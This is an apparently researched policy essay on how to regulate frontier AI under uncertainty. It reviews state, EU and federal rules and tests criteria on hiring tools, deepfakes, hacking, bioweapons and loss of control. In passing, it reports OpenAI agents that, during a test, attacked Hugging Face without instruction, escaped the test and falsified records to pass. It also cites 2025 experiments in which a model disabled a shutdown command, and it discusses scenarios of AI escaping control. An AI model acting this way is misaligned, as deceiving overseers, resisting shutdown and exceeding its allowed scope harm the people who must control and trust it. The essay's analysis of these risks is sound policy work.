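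Electricity and computers also reached nearly every industry, so breadth does not set AI apart. People can apply a general-purpose model to new work faster than they could apply a computer, because nobody has to program it for each task, but that is still a difference of degree.

It is harder to find an earlier technology that matches AI's autonomy. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, doing more damage than he intended. But the program only followed instructions he had written. OpenAI's agents chose a target nobody had given them, divided up the work and tried new approaches when old ones failed. Of the seven differences, autonomy is the only difference in kind that people have already observed, although the agents' underlying goal still came from the test.

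AI's unpredictability differs from that of earlier technologies in degree. Doctors, for example, used general anesthetics for more than a century without understanding how they worked, and learned about the side effects from experience. Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested than when it is in use, but testers can run a model far more often than they can try a drug. AI's social effects can also surprise people, as those of cars and social media did. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot seem to reinforce a user's delusions.

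Anyone with an AI model's files can copy them as easily as any other software, while reactors and aircraft are much harder to copy. Easy copying matters more when the software can act on its own, because a company can run tens of thousands of agents at once.

The concentration of AI development also differs only in degree from that of other industries. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and the market for large airliners is even more concentrated, since Boeing and Airbus dominate it.

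The closest precedent for loss of control is a living organism that spreads after people release it. Australian officials introduced cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar fields, and the country has never eradicated them. But toads don't anticipate attempts to remove them. An AI system that could copy itself, acquire computing power and outwit the people trying to stop it would differ in kind from any earlier technology, though nobody has observed such a system.

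### What became of the risks of 2023

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such dangers were hypothetical. Some of the harms people feared then have since occurred.

| Risk | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack outsiders without instructions to do so | Observed | The attack on Hugging Face |
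| Hackers use AI to carry out most of an attack | Observed | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model against about 30 organizations |
| AI substantially speeds up AI research | Observed | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| AI hides what it does or resists shutdown | Observed only in tests | Falsified records in OpenAI's hacking test; 2025 experiments in which a model disabled a shutdown command |
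| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Observed only in tests | Models do well on expert questions about viruses, but there is no known attack |
| AI improves itself without human help | Conjecture | AI does a growing share of the research, but people still direct it |
| People permanently lose control of AI, or die out because of it | Conjecture | Inference from the behavior of less capable systems |

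The falsified records are hard to classify. They appeared in a test, but nobody had designed it to tempt the agents into falsifying anything, so the records are better evidence than results from a staged experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. That is slightly too strong, since in January 2024 someone used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary, but nobody has shown that AI decided an election. Most observers did not foresee the harm that chatbots may do to vulnerable users. This supports the case for resilience, because a government can't write a specific rule against a harm that nobody has thought of.

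The warnings that came true also provide little evidence about the risk of extinction, which would require much more capable systems and the failure of every attempt to stop them.

### How both sides have revised their views

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also argued that it would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI itself. A new medical treatment, for example, needs clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, however intelligent its inventor is. In July 2026 Narayanan still defended the framework, but said it applied "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement made the future unlike the past.

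That September, Narayanan argued that automating every separate task would not cause a sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would help them stay in control. But he said they could lose that control in a fully closed loop, where AI develops AI without them. He called such a loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computation used in training.

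This is a large concession from the leading advocate of treating AI as a normal technology. A rule against fully automated AI research would restrict companies during development, and no earlier technology has needed such a rule. His argument about outside obstacles still applies to curing diseases, which requires clinical trials, but much less to hacking.

Lifland and colleagues, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research, have become more confident that this will happen soon. Until November 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They changed their forecasts largely because of METR's estimate for a single company, with most of the key evidence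 redacted, and they warned that their hurried modeling might contain errors.

Kokotajlo's record is still a reason to take the forecast seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor call his 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong. If the technology again advances as quickly as he predicts while society changes slowly, lawmakers will have time to deal with harms from everyday use, but much less time for dangers that arise inside AI companies.

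## How current AI law handles uncertain risks

Lawmakers in California, Brussels and Washington wrote rules for frontier models before anyone could say how dangerous the models would become. Most of these rules require developers to produce information but let them decide whether to release a model. In June 2026, the US government used an export law to take that decision away from one company.

### The veto of SB 1047

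California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan for the critical harms it defined. It would also have required them to take reasonable care and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation led to harm, the state attorney general could have sued for damages.

Opponents objected that nobody had observed harms of this kind. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" on the scale the bill described. In his veto message, Newsom called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

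### Can a demand for evidence prevent it?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring proof before passing any regulation can keep people from gathering that proof. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, though one could have helped other researchers. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers they notice in their products, because a plaintiff may obtain the documents, so a regulator who waits for such evidence may never get it.

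A run of successes can also be mistaken for proof of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. The whole shuttle fleet had made 24 successful flights by then, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 12 percent with 95 percent confidence.

Casper and colleagues conclude that the evidence needed to justify a rule should depend on the type of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Not knowing enough about a risk can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require the label. US Supreme Court justices reasoned similarly about benzene when they allowed monitoring on weaker evidence than a stricter exposure limit would need.

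The paper lists 15 process goals, including registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. By its count, the United States had fully met one of them by February 2025, by having a government AI safety institute, and the EU had met nine. SB 1047 combined a safety plan requirement with a ban on releasing risky models. Its opponents' demand for evidence had some force against the ban but little against the safety plan.

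The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by 17 researchers, and point out that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. But the article demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. It also supported a registry and incident reporting, though it did not say what regulators should do about either.

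A better objection is that process rules can produce poor evidence. If plaintiffs can use a company's risk assessment against it, the company has a reason to write a vague one. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. This would penalize a company for an unusually thin report, but it wouldn't help if every company's reports were thin. Companies also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers.

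Its historical argument is weaker. Tobacco companies did call for more research to delay regulation, which proves that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but their example is little help in judging how often the demand is reasonable.

### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had signed the article that Casper and colleagues criticize. Yet the report recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which are close to what Casper and colleagues recommend.

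The report argued that evidence can include more than observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison works well for hacking, where testers can watch a model break into a computer, but less well for loss of control. Physicists understood the bomb's mechanism far better than anyone understands how a much more capable AI system would behave.

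Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed. The California report proposed letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and having the government check it. California adopted much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that state bills were moving toward transparency and away from liability.

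### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries partly answer Helen Toner's objection that rules about releasing models miss dangers from their use inside the company.

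However, the company sets its own standard. It can weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

The incident rules have a bigger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. If no one is hurt, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

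The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but OpenAI's agents falsified records in a test designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covered the incident. The law's narrow definition probably helps explain why California needed subpoenas to seek details of OpenAI's other incidents. Ziosi agrees that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

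New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought it closer to SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, as KPMG explains. These audits can reveal that a company has broken its promises, but a company that promised little can still pass.

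So far, the three state frontier laws have not created the fifty different regimes that President Trump had complained state laws would produce. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three also let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

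The trade group CCIA warned that badly designed state laws would drive innovation elsewhere. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, the strictest of the three. That suggests the largest companies can afford to comply, though they may also welcome a rule that is expensive for smaller rivals.

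### Computation thresholds

The EU's AI Act also uses computation to decide which models need extra safeguards. Since August 2025 it has presumed that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue. A voluntary code of practice details how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies, and they give regulators more information than the American states require them to publish.

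Engineers can estimate the computation used in training, C, with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters (the numerical weights the model uses at each step), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take slightly more than 10^26 operations.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and 3 percent of the American one, yet V3 was the basis for R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), V3's final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, far below SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million, so part of the bill's definition would have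 been out of date within months.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that thresholds based on training computation have another weakness, because they exclude the computing power a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, gave better answers when it had more computing power to think about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Regulators also have to decide what counts as training when, for instance, a company restarts a failed run or uses one model to write training data for another.

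Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

Casper and colleagues defend using thresholds to trigger process duties, because a company whose harmless model exceeds the threshold only has to do some extra paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too much, but it does not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

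Officials can reduce the problem by using the threshold as a starting point. The European Commission can classify a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, since amending a statute takes much longer. They admit that this gives unelected officials more power. They also admit that SB 1047's drafters probably added the cost limit to reassure start-ups.

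### Duties triggered by a measured ability

A rule can instead depend on a model's abilities. President Trump took this approach to hacking in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order told agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

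Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models, which ruled out the "FDA for AI" that Kevin Hassett had suggested a month earlier. Trump probably had little choice, because he would have needed authority from Congress to require licenses, according to another Just Security article.

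Hacking suits this kind of trigger because testers can observe it directly. But a voluntary system can't bind a developer who refuses to take part, and the order does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass the tests. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials chose a sensible threshold and apply it equally.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn more generally that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its model if its own discovery of one triggers new duties. Government testing weakens that incentive, as long as the company has to hand over the model. A mandatory basic test for every large developer would weaken it further, because a company could no longer avoid the duties by staying ignorant.

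### Rules aimed at the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than each model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. A covered company's duties could include protecting trade secrets, screening employees and controlling how it uses AI internally.

They compare frontier developers to banks. A drug maker's later actions usually do not make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Combining models can also create dangers. A company might own a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Testing either model alone could miss the risk of using them together.

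Spending is easier to measure than a model's abilities, and the list of the biggest spenders changes slowly. But a rule based on spending misses small companies that modify a downloaded or stolen model. SB 53 has the same gap, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with both a large model and $500 million in revenue. A spending trigger works best for risks that only the leading developers can create, such as those from fully automated AI research.

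### Paying for the ability to act later

Governments can also spend money preparing to regulate. Winter and Bullock want them to hire experts, build secure ways to share information and pay for model testing, while avoiding heavy restrictions for now. This applies the idea of option value to the government itself. The spending can begin without a triggering event, and companies would mostly have to report information and cooperate with audits.

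The burden on companies could be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving humanity's most important invention would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on how much the spending would improve the outcome, which they don't estimate. The same reasoning would support almost any program with some chance of helping, so a government still has to decide which ones are worth funding.

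Spending on expertise also achieves little if the experts have no legal powers. In early 2026 CAISI, the federal testing center, could not require developers to submit a model or delay its release. Its parent agency, the Commerce Department, soon found that it had the power to restrict models, but it had published no criteria for using that power.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking capabilities. Anthropic said the flaw was minor and that other companies' models had it too. The company couldn't quickly separate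 foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Commerce regularly sends companies private letters of this type, for example about selling chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the legal basis was also new. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreigner. Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers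 thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

Lutnick exempted some trusted users of Mythos on June 26 and withdrew the controls at the end of the month. Anthropic then restored global access to Fable, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. The government approved a wider release in July.

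The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events left the system voluntary in name only, because other developers had seen what could happen to them. It is persuasive about the pressure on companies, though a licensing law would normally have given them more protection. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

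The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy sued for information, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covered. The James Madison Institute, which opposed mandatory checks, had recommended that companies share models with the government voluntarily. The events of June showed that officials can block a model even when the formal system is voluntary.

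### Compared with other hazards

All these measures are stricter than the treatment of ordinary software. Compared with more dangerous products, the results vary:

| Measure | Closest comparison | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Plants that store toxic chemicals | Laxer, except for the Illinois audits |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Industrial chemicals sold in the EU | About equally strict |
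| US executive order of June 2 | Drugs, aircraft and reactors | Much laxer |
| US export controls of June 12 | Hacking software | Much stricter |

The state laws resemble securities law, as Akerman observes, because they make companies disclose risks and leave the public to judge them. Federal rules for chemical plants go further by requiring any plant that holds more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine to analyze the worst possible release and run a prevention program that meets federal standards. The plant's owner must also investigate near misses, most of which SB 53 does not cover. But the plant needs a safety audit only every three years and can usually do it itself, whereas Illinois requires AI companies to have an outside audit every year.

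Under European law on industrial chemicals, quantity also determines who must produce evidence. A company that makes or imports at least one ton of a substance a year must register it with safety data before selling it, and larger quantities require more data. Officials do not approve each substance, but they can restrict it later. The AI Act works in much the same way, except that there are no standard tests for loss of control as there are for toxicity.

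The June 2 order is less strict than the rules for drugs, aircraft and reactors because a company can refuse to take part. Letting companies refuse is hard to defend when a model could help someone attack hospitals or power grids, unless mandatory testing would do more harm by delaying useful defenses than it would prevent.

Ten days later the government went to the other extreme. Its June 12 letter required Anthropic to get a license before a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could use the company's own model. By contrast, American export rules have since 2022 let companies sell most hacking tools to private customers in friendly countries without an individual license.

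## Criteria for regulating a technology differently, applied to cases

Wang and colleagues generally want rules about uses and harms. They would let lawmakers base a rule on a technology's technical properties only under three conditions:

- Technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the technology-specific rule exceed its harms.

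Nuclear power is a clear example of a technology that warrants different regulation. A meltdown does such severe and lasting damage that punishing the operator afterward would come too late, so governments control access to nuclear material and prescribe safety procedures. Some cities have also barred their own agencies from using facial recognition because officials thought the harm from mass surveillance and wrongful arrests outweighed the benefits.

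### What the three conditions leave open

Wang and colleagues want evidence that a risk is plausible, but don't say how much. They count loss of control over AI among the catastrophic risks, and say it is nearly impossible to give such risks a precise probability. Someone who expects AI to escape human control and someone who considers the idea science fiction could both apply the test honestly and reach opposite results. The rulings on leaded gasoline and benzene suggest requiring less evidence when the harm would be larger or the rule is less burdensome.

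The word "demonstrably" requires lawmakers to show that neutral rules fail, but nobody is responsible for proving the danger. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. This arrangement is fair when a safe product can pass a known test. Where no such test exists, it is more reasonable for the government to describe the danger and the evidence for it, and for the developer, which has the model, to run tests and hand over the results.

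Finally, because evidence changes, Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to plan regular reviews from the start, but they don't say what happens if a review never takes place. For reversible harm, a rule could lapse on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. For irreversible harm, it is safer to keep the rule in force and require the agency to justify it publicly by that date.

### Six more criteria

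The earlier precedents supply criteria that fill most of these gaps:

- Mechanism: someone can describe the steps from the technology to the harm and give evidence for them. The European court required something like this in the Pfizer case, when it refused to accept conjecture.
- Irreversibility: people could not undo the harm. This comes from Arrow and Fisher's work on the value of waiting. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add speed, because a remedy can arrive too late even for damage that people could have limited.
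- Warning: small failures come first and resemble the large one, as the 787's smoking batteries did.
- Liability: victims can identify and sue a company that can pay. This condenses Shavell's factors.
- Measurement: a regulator can test for the danger, which Carpenter and Ezell consider essential for approval.
- Review: the rule has a date or an event that forces officials to reconsider it. The National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA show the value of this.

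These criteria don't produce a score, but a case for regulating a technology differently must at least state how the technology would cause harm. Irreversible harm, a lack of warning and weak liability each strengthen the case for acting before anyone is hurt. A regulator can set a limit on a danger it can measure, but should otherwise begin by collecting information.

### Acting early and singling out AI

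People often merge the decision to act before a harm occurs with the decision to write a rule only for AI. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, who complain that the media call them all "AI legislation". All four combinations are possible:

| | Rule for any technology | Rule specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feared harm occurs | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, however the customer designed it | California's SB 53, on catastrophic risks |
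| After the harm has occurred | Age discrimination law, applied to hiring software | California's SB 243, on companion chatbots and suicide |

An argument about when to regulate doesn't settle whether to single out AI. Opponents of SB 1047 said both that the harms it targeted were hypothetical and that existing law already covered them. If they were right only about existing law, lawmakers might still have needed an early rule, but one that wasn't specific to AI. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) recommends asking what unique factor of AI needs regulation, which helps decide whether to single out AI but not when to regulate.

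The criteria give these results for five uses of AI:

| | Hiring tool | Fake sexual images | Software flaws | Biological weapon | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear mechanism? | Yes | Yes, observed | Yes, observed | Yes, partly tested | Disputed |
| Is the harm irreversible? | Partly | Largely | Sometimes, and fast | Yes | Yes |
| Do small failures give warning? | Yes | Yes | Usually | Perhaps not | Unclear |
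| Can liability work? | Mostly | Against known culprits | Partly | No | No |
| Can regulators measure the danger? | Yes | Yes | Fairly well | Partly | Barely |
| Is a neutral rule practical? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

### A hiring tool

Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that he and other applicants could use the 1967 federal age discrimination law to challenge a practice that disproportionately harms older people, even if nobody intended the harm (HR Dive, 2026).

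More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also says that customers configure its features differently and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined.

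Regulators can measure this kind of harm. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Since 1978, American agencies have treated a ratio below four-fifths as a rough sign of discrimination. Choosing which measure to use is harder, because researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and many conflict.

The criteria support ordinary discrimination law plus a duty for employers to keep records and tell applicants how they were screened. Applicants need that information because they won't sue over an injury they don't know about, and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) points out that people may not notice harms of this kind. Illinois added a similar notice duty to its general human rights law, effective January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

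Colorado passed a separate AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new version drops the required impact assessments. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Companies must then tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The law seems inconsistent with treating similar harms alike, because it excludes spreadsheets without machine learning. An employer that rejected applicants using a simple spreadsheet formula might owe them no explanation.

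The main disagreement is over whether discrimination law needs any such supplement. AEI said of Colorado's original law that a state should simply bar discrimination, whatever the means. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the replacement exempts many likely users and doesn't let individuals sue. New York City's experience gives AEI some support, since a special law can do little if officials don't enforce it. The city requires bias audits of hiring tools, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem among the 32 companies they checked, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

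### Sexual images made without consent

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. This harm is no longer hypothetical, but lawmakers still have to decide whether rules against it should single out AI.

Nearly every American state bans fake intimate images, and a 2025 federal law also requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request. These rules work against a former boyfriend the victim can name but poorly against an anonymous stranger, and other people can copy an image before the platform removes it. AI makes the problem worse because anyone can use it to make a fake in seconds without skill.

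The criteria therefore support keeping the general ban on publication and also requiring providers of image generators to block fake intimate pictures of real people. Lawmakers could review this requirement every two years, using tests of how often the filters fail and how often they block legitimate images.

The strongest objection is that filters will stop lawful expression without stopping determined abusers. A generator can't verify that the person in a photograph has consented, so it would have to refuse some consensual requests. People can also remove the filter from a model they have downloaded. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could discourage parody and satire. But a narrow rule on sexual images of identifiable people threatens much less political speech, and a filter that stops casual users would still prevent many injuries.

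### A model that finds and exploits software flaws

Anthropic's Mythos found decades-old flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Attacks can also spread too fast for a court to help. In 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that the United States attributed to the Russian military, spread worldwide within hours. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

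People wrote NotPetya, so a rule that doesn't single out AI is useful here. Governments can require hospitals and power companies to fix known flaws quickly, whether a person or an AI finds them. But that requirement doesn't address a developer whose agents attack outsiders during a test, or a model that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

The criteria support an additional AI-specific rule requiring developers to test a model's hacking ability before release, secure those tests, and give defenders access to a highly capable model first. The length of that head start should depend on how fast defenders can fix flaws. Suppose a model reveals 1,000 serious flaws and defenders can fix 100 a week. They would need ten weeks to fix them all, but after 30 days, the longest period in President Trump's voluntary system, they would have fixed about 430.

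A good time to review a restriction on releasing a model is when someone publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download. After that, holding back other models does little to stop attackers and may deprive defenders of better tools.

In an April 2026 opinion article for China Daily, an adjunct professor in Hong Kong argued that rules prompted by the "Mythos crisis" would be premature. He preferred light, flexible oversight in close cooperation with companies. The attack on Hugging Face three months later weakened the case for relying on cooperation. A more lasting objection is that a head start favors the organizations a developer selects. A small hospital outside that group has to wait for protection, so the rule should require developers to share fixes widely.

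### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" in which someone who intends harm needs a biological idea, then data such as a virus's genome, then a living organism, which they have to grow, test and spread. AI helps most with the steps that depend on knowledge. The later steps still require materials, equipment and practical skill.

Suppose an attacker must complete five steps and has a 20 percent chance at each, or 1 in 3,125 overall. If AI raises the chance to 80 percent at two of the steps, the attacker becomes 16 times as likely to succeed, at about 1 in 195. If DNA suppliers then screen their orders and cut the chance of obtaining the material from 20 percent to 2 percent, the overall chance falls to about 1 in 1,950. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a technology-neutral rule at one step can offset most of the danger that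 AI adds at others.

The neutral rule may fail, however, if AI helps someone find a method that uses materials nobody screens. The harm could be a pandemic, a failed attempt might go unnoticed, and no developer could pay for the damage. The criteria therefore support acting early with both kinds of rule. Suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA, and developers would test their most capable models, stop them from giving dangerous help and protect their weights from theft. Biologists with a legitimate need could apply for wider access.

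Critics doubt that AI adds much to what people can already find online. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on laboratory questions matched to their specialties. But that summer the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet.

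The trial is good evidence that answering questions is different from doing the work. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. Repeating it with each generation of models would give regulators a reason to tighten or loosen the safeguards.

### Loss of control

Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control over an AI system. OpenAI's agents escaped their test and falsified records, which makes parts of the mechanism for such a loss more credible, but they seem to have done this to get a passing score. People still disagree about whether a more capable system would seek lasting power and succeed.

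The criteria conflict most in the case of permanent loss of control over AI. The harm would be irreversible and liability could do nothing about it, which favors early action. But the mechanism is disputed and there are no accepted tests, which count against a heavy restriction. A technology-neutral rule can secure data centers, but rules about a system's behavior have to be specific to AI because no other technology poses the same danger.

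On balance, the criteria support duties that produce evidence. Developers would report every serious attempt by a system to evade controls, even if nobody was hurt. They would also need an outside review before letting AI conduct AI research without people approving the main steps. Officials could agree in advance to impose stricter limits after certain findings, such as a system copying itself to outside computers against instructions.

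LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's reporting duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act defines this by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an escape that did no damage might not count.

Some people think even these duties are premature. Druzin and colleagues describe the legal scholar John McGinnis's argument that AI's benefits are certain, while there is no consensus on existential risk. They also describe the related view that regulators should wait until they know more. This is a good argument against a ban, but regulators will learn little by waiting if companies can keep incidents secret.

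The stronger disagreement comes from those who think reporting is far too weak. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and thousands of others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. If humanity might not recover from the first serious failure, reports of smaller ones may not help. The criteria can't settle this disagreement because it depends on the probability of such a failure, which nobody can measure. Under the criteria, though, supporters of a ban need to specify what evidence would justify ending it.

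### Recombinant DNA and electricity

A list written with AI in mind might simply reproduce its author's views about AI, so it helps to try it on older technologies.

In 1975 biologists could describe how an engineered gene might spread through gut bacteria. An organism that multiplied outside the laboratory might be impossible to recall, and an epidemic could begin before anyone noticed a smaller accident. Injured laboratory workers could sue, but victims of an epidemic could hardly trace its source to know whom to sue. Precautions for known germs did not cover bacteria considered harmless. The criteria support strict, specific early rules, experiments to check the danger, and loosening the rules after 1979, when the polyoma experiments gave reassuring results.

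This isn't an independent check, since the criterion about review came partly from the same case. Electricity is a better test. By 1889, tangled high-voltage wires hung over New York's streets. That October, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire and died in front of a crowd. The next month Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely.

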